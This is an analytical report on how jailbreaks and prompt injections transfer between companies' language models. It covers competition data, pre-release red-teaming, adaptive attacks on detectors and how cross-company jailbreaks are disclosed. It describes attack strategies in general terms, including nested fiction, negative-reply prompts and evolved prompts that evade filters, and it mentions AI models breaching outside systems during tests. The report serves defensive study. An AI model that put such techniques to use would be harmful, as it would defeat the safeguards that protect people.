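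The average combines very different results. Missed GCG attacks fell by 57%, but missed attacks from AutoDAN, a program that evolves more readable prompts, fell by only 7.7%. The harmless prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, so the 98% may not hold for a nurse asking about overdoses. OPT-125M never had safety training, so its harmful drafts don't always mean that a jailbreak worked on it. The drafts may simply help Llama-Guard recognize the subject of a confusing prompt, which would still be useful.

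An attacker who knows about the system would look for prompts that break the large model but get harmless drafts from the small one. Cai and colleagues didn't test this attack, but they argue that it would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, which makes their gradients hard to combine. A program like AutoDAN doesn't need gradients, because it alters the text and keeps the versions that score best. Its user could add a penalty for harmful drafts to the score. Keeping the draft model secret, or changing it often, would make the attack harder.

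### When "monoculture" is the right word

The term "monoculture" is accurate when a large share of products call one hosted model. It implies that the component is dominant as well as shared, which is why Geer hesitated to apply it to OpenSSL. Applying it to a language model therefore requires figures on how widely the model is used. The term is also reasonable for an open model and its lightly modified copies if someone has checked that the copies still fail on the same attacks.

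For models that companies train separately, "correlated failure" is a better term than "monoculture". Correlated failure can be measured, and the term doesn't suggest a common component that someone could repair. The usual remedy for a monoculture is to switch to something less common, but whether an attack on a language model succeeds depends heavily on the target's resistance, as the gap between Qwen3 VL and Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition showed. A company worried about prompt injection would probably gain more from choosing a resistant model than an unusual one.

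## What can a test of one model before release miss?

Before releasing a model, a developer usually red-teams it, meaning that people and programs try to break it. This tests the model only against the attacks they find in the time they have. Meanwhile, other people are attacking other companies' models, and some of their attacks may work on the new model from its first day. Even many hours of testing one model in isolation can therefore give less assurance than the developer might expect.

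### Attacks that are older than the model

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much red-teaming one company did for a large open model, Beam, which it released in November 2026. Two outside firms spent 1,500 hours attacking Beam and earlier versions of it across 13 kinds of harm, an average of about 115 hours per kind. The company's own testers made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours.

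People attacking other models make far more attempts than the developer's testers do. In the second Gray Swan competition, participants made about 272,000 attempts in three weeks, and about one in 31 succeeded. At that rate, it took roughly 84,000 attempts to produce the 2,679 successful attacks in the organizers' transfer test, and anyone who starts with that many benefits from all of that work. Unlike the developer's testers, attackers also have no deadline, and they can try their whole collection on each new model.

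If testers make 300 attempts at one harmful task and all of them fail, the success rate for attempts like theirs is probably below 1%. That estimate does not apply to attacks that have already worked on another model, because someone selected them from thousands of failures. Even if each of 2,679 such attacks had only a 0.1% chance of working on the new model, the chance that at least one worked would be about 93% if they were independent. Real attacks are often near-copies of one another, so the true chance would be lower, but a large collection can be dangerous even if very few of its attacks transfer.

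The first Gray Swan competition provided a small example of this. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that this may have inflated its attack success rate, presumably because participants already had attacks perfected on other models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, an interview from September 2026, describes jailbreaks that worked on small open models and then transferred directly to leading systems. Neither case shows how often attacks transfer this way.

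### Reruns on models outside the competitions

The competition organizers also ran the collected attacks on a few models that participants had never faced, which partly tests the argument.

For the 2025 collection, the organizers used a stricter judge to filter the successful attacks, then kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario. This left 4,700 attacks, or about 107 for each of the 44 scenarios. They tried the attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. The organizers report that the attacks also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Google and OpenAI both had other models in the competition, so some of the attacks may have exploited weaknesses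 shared by models from the same company.

For the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues give exact rates for two models that had not taken part.

| Model outside the competition | Old attacks tried | Success rate | Successes (approx.) | Closest relative in the competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,679 | 16% | 430 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%) |
| Kimi K2 without reasoning | 2,449 | 35% | 860 | Kimi K2 Thinking (30%) |

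About 430 old attacks therefore worked on Gemini 3 Pro at the first try, without anyone searching for new ones.

Gemini 3 Pro's predecessor was the source of 344 of the attacks. Even if all of them worked on Gemini 3 Pro, at least 70 of the successes must have come from attacks found on other companies' models. A more realistic guess might be that half of them worked, in which case about 11% of the attacks from other companies' models did too. Attacks found on Kimi K2's reasoning version can explain at most 211 of the roughly 860 successes against Kimi K2, so more than 600 came from other companies' models.

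These reruns show that a new model can have hundreds of weaknesses that people could find without studying it. They don't show what Google's testers missed, because Google may have known about the weaknesses and released the model anyway, or relied on filters to block such attacks. The attacker also had an advantage, because each attack ran in the scenario it was written for. Someone using the same attack against a real assistant would probably have to adapt it to a different task.

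A successor can also resist many attacks that worked on the older model. The same collection of attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro about a third as often as on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes the attacks found on that model.

### Running the old attacks before release

Transfer also reduces the work of testing, because a developer can run the old attacks too. Trying 2,679 finished attacks once each takes far less work than making tens of thousands of attempts to find them. The developer can do this before release, when weaknesses are easiest to fix. For an open model like Beam, this may be the only good opportunity to fix them, since later fixes don't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

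However, passing such a test is only weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks. Reflection AI planted one fixed message, written as if it came from the user, in the emails and other material that an agent reads while working. The template is the default attack from AgentDojo, a public set of tests from 2024. Reflection AI tested each model against it 949 times in one simulated environment and 560 times in another.

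| Model | First environment | Second environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% |

The old attack still identifies the weakest models, but it can't distinguish between the strongest ones because it almost never works on them. A short instruction telling the agent to treat whatever it reads as data reduced Beam's rates to 0.3% and 0.0%. Reflection AI states that other attacks could still succeed even when the rate is zero, and that the test doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model or the added instruction.

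Dziemian and colleagues also warn that fixed test sets in general can miss new attacks. They cite research in which attacks designed for particular defenses easily got past them, even though earlier tests had reported an attack success rate of 0%. A developer can also make a test set useless by training on it, since the model may learn to recognize those attacks but not the trick behind them. The organizers of the 2025 competition planned to keep their leaderboard private for this reason.

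Old attacks reveal even less about the most robust models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, resisted nearly all the attacks found on other models. The developer of such a model would probably learn more from new attacks tailored to it.

Old attacks were still a better starting point than a typical new attempt, even against Opus, the hardest target. Attacks borrowed from other models succeeded against it about 0.9% to 1.7% of the time, depending on how many of Opus's own attacks worked again. That is two to three times the 0.5% success rate of participants' attempts on Opus during the competition.

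### Hours to a working jailbreak

Another way to measure a model's resistance is to record how long experts take to break it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has done this for several companies' systems. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, they have found one for every system tested.

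Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work at AISI, gives several comparisons:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

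The 10 minutes and the 7 hours in the first row measure different kinds of work, so they don't establish that the newer system was about 40 times harder to break. On the older system, the testers used a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it. On the newer system, they had to develop a new attack. The difference therefore depends partly on whether a ready-made attack existed, and not only on how well each company had protected its system.

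A time-to-break figure also depends on the attacks known when it was measured, so it can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a developer's testers need seven hours to break a new model. If someone then publishes an attack on a competitor's model that also works on this one, the next attacker may need only 10 minutes.

The testers' experience also affects the figures. AISI's team has spent two years attacking systems from most of the leading companies, so it brings ideas from earlier targets to each new one. A team that had seen only one company's models might take longer to find an attack on the same model, and so report that it was safer. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did, but a novice with a copy of a working attack might not.

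AISI attributes the improvements mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, such as extra training and separate programs that monitor conversations. More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from the 2025 Gray Swan competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so a developer can't assume that a smarter model will resist the attacks that worked on its predecessor.

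Davies calls the number of hours a rough measure and expects attackers to become more sophisticated as defenses improve. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools become common, the amount of computing an attack requires may matter more than the hours of expert work.

### Who can test across companies

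A developer can test its model against attacks found on other models only if it has access to those attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave the participating companies the attacks on their own models and on open models, but not those on competitors' closed models. Of the 2,679 attacks in the collection, 957 were found on the four open models and 272 on OpenAI's two models, so under these rules OpenAI would see 46%. It would not see the 337 attacks found on Claude models, including the 44 from Opus, which transfer best.

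This restriction is reasonable because a company would not want its competitors to hold hundreds of working attacks on its products. Gray Swan instead runs the full collection on a model when its developer asks. The developer can then learn how many attacks work without seeing them, although it may need to see at least some to fix the weaknesses they exploit.

The test of Beam shows a less direct way to use shared attacks. Gray Swan tested the model with Shade, an automated attacker that it had trained partly on techniques from its competitions. Shade could try up to 200 times in each scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but with so many attempts, Shade found at least one working attack in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry.

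Unlike a fixed collection of attacks, an attacker like Shade can apply old ideas to new situations. But Gray Swan trained the version of Shade that writes prompt injections by having it attack Claude models. Its results on Beam therefore depend partly on how well techniques for attacking Claude transfer to Beam, and it might have found more weaknesses if it had trained on Beam. Reflection AI mentions this training and advises caution in comparing models on this test.

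Shared testing has also become more regular. Gray Swan held its prompt injection competition in late 2025 and several times in 2026, most recently in August. Reflection AI entered Beam in a separate three-week contest that it co-sponsored with other developers. Participants in that contest attack agents set up the way companies deploy them.

Government institutes can see more than any one company. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, received all the attacks from the second competition. AISI has announced work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards. Such an institute could try an attack found on one company's model against another company's model before release, though its agreements with the companies may limit what it can reuse or disclose.

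Independent groups can compare models after release. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports on tests of four companies' models under identical conditions. The testers estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Such a comparison shows which models are weak, but it shows whether the same attack works on several of them only if the testers also try each successful attack on the others.

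Companies can also test each other's models, which exposes each model to tests that its developer didn't design. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did this with some of their own safety tests and published the results. OpenAI's tests included jailbreaks. However, both companies had already released the models, so the results came too late to affect those releases.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't specifically require them to try attacks found on other companies' models. The accompanying code of practice, published in 2025, asks developers to gather information from beyond the model itself, such as research literature and records of past incidents. A developer could reasonably treat known attacks on other models as part of this information, but could also follow the code without running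 many of them.

### What a test report should include

A developer should state in its test report which outside attacks the testers tried, how recent those attacks were, and which models they came from. Hours of testing and an overall success rate can't replace these details.

The source models matter because most attacks in a collection may come from models that are easy to break. In the second competition's collection, five of the 13 models supplied more than half of the attacks, while Opus supplied only 1.6%. Suppose a new model resists every attack except 22 of the 44 found on Opus. The overall attack success rate would be 22 out of 2,679, or 0.8%, which looks excellent. But the rate for the Opus attacks alone would be 50%, and a developer who saw it would know that the model has a serious weakness to the strongest attacks.

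A developer may already have trained its model on older attacks, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. The test report should therefore give the date when people found the newest attacks and the date when training ended, and say whether the developer used any of the attacks in training. A developer could use older attacks to find and fix weaknesses, and save the newest ones for a final test. That test would be closer to conditions after release, when people use attacks that the developer has never seen.

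Testers should also report the number of tries for each attack and whether filters were on. Testing with the filters off shows how well the model resists attacks without help, and testing with them on shows how well the system that customers use resists them. Both results are useful for a closed model, since an attack that only a filter blocks may work if the company changes the filter. For an open model, the result without filters matters more, because anyone who downloads the model can run it that way.

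## Who is told when a jailbreak works on several companies' models?

No rule determines who is told about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The person who finds it usually has to choose which companies to tell, and may have signed an agreement that limits the choice. Software engineers use a procedure called coordinated disclosure for flaws that affect many companies. Researchers and companies have begun to adapt it to language models, with mixed results.

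### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that can repair it and delays publication. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can inform them all, agree on a date, and publish a notice once repairs are available. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures since 1988. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the procedure as a compromise that researchers and companies reached after a long struggle. Companies traditionally got a few months to make repairs but couldn't suppress a finding forever, and in the meantime the finder could privately tell others who were affected.

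Anthropic looks for flaws in other people's software and follows a version of this procedure. It aims to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or once a repair is out. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of them, about 12%, had been repaired (Anthropic, 2026). Telling the right people evidently doesn't guarantee a quick repair, although many of the reports may have been recent.

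Early warnings can also reach some companies and not others, as happened with Heartbleed.

### Two jailbreaks and eight services

CERT/CC applied the procedure to language models in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025). The first jailbreak, reported by David Kuzsmar, places one fictional scenario inside another. The second, reported by Jacob Liddle, begins by asking a model how it should not reply. CERT/CC states that the first worked with almost the same wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI.

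CERT/CC published the note on April 25, 2025. Some companies had much more warning than others.

| Company | Date of notice | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | No |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | No |
| X (for Grok) | April 8 | 17 | No |
| Microsoft (for Copilot) | None listed | – | No |

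CERT/CC writes that various companies provided statements and changed their services, but its note includes only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek called the first report a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and said that the model had made up the supposedly secret information in the example. It didn't deny that the prompt got past its safeguards, but disputed whether this kind of flaw belonged in such a report. CERT/CC marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak and "Unknown" for the second, even though it says both worked on DeepSeek's service.

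The other companies may have fixed their models without announcing it. CERT/CC had earlier published a note on a jailbreak of ChatGPT alone, and OpenAI mitigated the problem and supplied a statement thanking the finder. Two notes are too few to show that companies respond less openly when they share a weakness.

CERT/CC considered the two jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought an attack was more likely because they worked on several companies' models. The note gives no success rates, model versions or numbers of tries, so readers can't tell how reliably the jailbreaks transferred or check whether a newer model still has the weakness.

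A later disclosure went further, though it concerned a privacy leak and not a jailbreak. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers private information from indirect traces instead of reading it. It reports that the researchers, with help from Microsoft, notified 28 providers of language models in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed defenses between August and October, and the researchers published in November. Although the technical problem was definite and providers had five months to fix it, some declined to, and several never answered repeated messages.

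Companies that receive the same private warning don't necessarily inform the public together either. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests run by the company Irregular in which AI models breached outside systems. Irregular considered the breaches a single issue and told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about them in late July. The four companies disclosed them separately, with Google last.

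### What a finder may tell a second company

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programs for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To join, a researcher has to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Participants in Anthropic's program may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks outside it without "express consent", and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. It is unclear whether a participant may tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model.

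Anthropic's rules for ordinary software flaws are more permissive. Its general bug bounty allows researchers to report similar flaws in other organizations' services. Anthropic asked them to send a separate report to every affected organization under an earlier policy, which it closed in May (Anthropic, 2026). Both policies exclude jailbreaks and direct people who find them to an email address.

There is a practical reason to treat a jailbreak that transfers differently from similar mistakes in two companies' own code. The same jailbreak text works on both companies' models, so telling the second company about it gives that company a working attack on a competitor's product. With similar coding mistakes, a report to one company may reveal little about how to attack the other.

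Anthropic accepted that risk in mid-2026 when it opened a program for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The program doesn't pay, and it covers only that model and that kind of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to pressure from the US government, which had restricted access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak.

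Email is a poor substitute for such a program. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a record of known dangers could help someone sue them. They may be right, but an understaffed safety team could also leave reports unanswered.

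Both writers find jailbreaks professionally and write from that perspective. They accept that confidentiality has a purpose, since publishing a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed could help someone cause serious harm. They want agreements to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They also want agreements to explicitly let researchers tell governments, and tell other companies when a jailbreak affects several model families.

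### Sharing among the companies

A finder's silence would matter less if the first company passed the jailbreak on. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies support, agreed to exchange information voluntarily, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the things they may exchange.

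The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared whole collections of jailbreaks. This could be more useful than sharing them one at a time, because each company could test a new model against another's collection before release. But the Forum gives no figures for how many jailbreaks the companies shared, how quickly they shared them, or how many fixes followed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask it to publish how much the companies use the agreement.

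*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The survey could have missed the Forum's exchanges, which are confidential and would be hard for outsiders to see. Still, someone who reports a jailbreak to one member has no assurance that the others will hear of it.

The Forum's membership also limits who is told. Meserole (2026), its executive director, testified in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which offer three of the eight services in the CERT/CC note, are not members. Alibaba and Moonshot are not members either, and their open models were easier to break than the Claude and GPT models in the 2026 prompt injection competition. Since attacks tend to transfer from robust models to weaker ones, companies outside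 the Forum may most need a warning. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

### One report for many recipients

Outside researchers have proposed a coordinator that doesn't depend on companies' willingness to help competitors. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize a proposal by 34 authors and observe that many researchers report flaws to only one developer or to none. The proposal includes a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to every affected company.

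FLARE-AI is a free tool that carries out part of this plan. Longpre and colleagues found in their survey that reporting forms had 7 to 53 fields and that only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

With FLARE-AI, the finder fills in one form. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the finder must report to the authorities instead. The form has up to about 30 fields, six of them required. The tool then suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report, and the finder decides which to include. The reports are machine-readable.

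CERT/CC can receive these reports through VINCE, its system for handling software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists review each report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, points out that someone who finds a flaw in one model usually doesn't check whether other companies' models have it too. CERT/CC could check this across platforms.

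That step matters because the tool has no evidence that a jailbreak transfers if the finder has tried it on only one model. The direction of transfer could help a coordinator decide when to warn companies. If a jailbreak works on one of the most robust models, the coordinator could reasonably warn most companies immediately. If it comes from a weak model, the coordinator could test it on other models first to avoid sending many false alarms.

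Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Longpre and colleagues leave for later work flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or products that call the same model. A single report of such a flaw might concern the most products.

Governments may also begin to receive these reports. A US executive order of June 2, 2026 provided for a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to take part and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would notify companies and governments at the same time, set a deadline for repairs, and publish how long each company took. FLARE-AI handles only the notification.

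### How serious is a shared jailbreak?

A coordinator with many reports has to decide which are urgent, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed how little people agree on this. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had seen Amazon's findings, thought the prompts supported defensive work.

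Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks and runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). As Anthropic explains, assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- On how many different attack tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
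- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 whatever the other answers would have been.

None of the four questions is about how many companies' models are affected. The second measures universality, not transfer, so a jailbreak that works on eight companies' models can get the same score as one that works on a single model. Assessors could still raise the level for a shared jailbreak, much as CERT/CC treated two low-severity jailbreaks as more dangerous because they worked on so many services.

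The first question could even lower the score of a shared jailbreak. Suppose one prompt unlocks the same dangerous ability in five equally capable models. Each company could argue that its model adds little, because an attacker could get the same help from the other four. Assessors can avoid this mistake by leaving out of the comparison any help that other models give only when jailbroken.

### Are jailbreaks suited to this procedure?

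Google has long treated jailbreaks separately from security flaws. Its 2023 rules excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session but accepted prompt injections that secretly changed a victim's account (Google, 2023). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that a later program excludes both, although Google still encourages people to report them by other means. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google excludes them because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

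The evidence partly supports Google. Safety training rarely removes a weakness completely, so blocking one prompt may leave many others that work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves cite research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Reporting these one by one could keep a safety team busy without making the model much safer.

They reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. A narrow repair can also be quick. In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. A filter like this leaves the underlying vulnerability in place, but it can protect people while work on a longer-term fix continues. Google's objection is therefore a better argument against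 expecting a permanent repair than against accepting reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting options inside Google's products. These let a user flag a particular answer but not explain the method that produced it, which a team working on a long-term solution would probably want to know.

Secrecy is a more difficult problem, because every additional company that receives a jailbreak could leak it. If each company independently had a 2% chance of leaking it before publication, the chance of at least one leak would be 15% with eight companies and 43% with 28. A leak would also raise the jailbreak's severity on Anthropic's scale, because a confidential technique would become easy to obtain.

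Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore doesn't keep reports, but each recipient still has a copy. A coordinator could reduce this danger by sending a company only a general description at first, then the full prompt once the company has named a small team to receive it.

A repair to open-source software can reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new code, so it helps if everyone installs it at once. A company that hosts a closed model can add a filter without showing anyone how it works, which makes it safer for companies to act at different speeds. Open models are harder to fit into the procedure, because a coordinator who waited for every downloaded copy to be repaired would never publish.

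It also isn't clear when a jailbreak is new or serious enough to report. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researcher withheld the prompts but didn't warn the companies before publication, considering it unnecessary because the general strategies were already public. CERT/CC might have disagreed, since its note concerned a jailbreak based on fiction, a strategy that was familiar well before 2025.

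Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sets a more explicit test. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of a flaw if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause real harm, and a specific technical fix is feasible. It generally counts universal jailbreaks among such flaws. The third condition leaves room for the same dispute, because a company that shares Google's view could say that no specific fix exists.

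Companies also need a common test for whether a model is affected. A company that gets 20 refusals in 20 tries can't rule out a success rate as high as 14%. It might also have tested with filters that don't protect customers who use the model another way. A coordinator could ask every company to run the same prompts the same number of times, use the same judge, and report results with and without filters. It would then have to choose the success rate at which a model counts as affected and state it in the notice.
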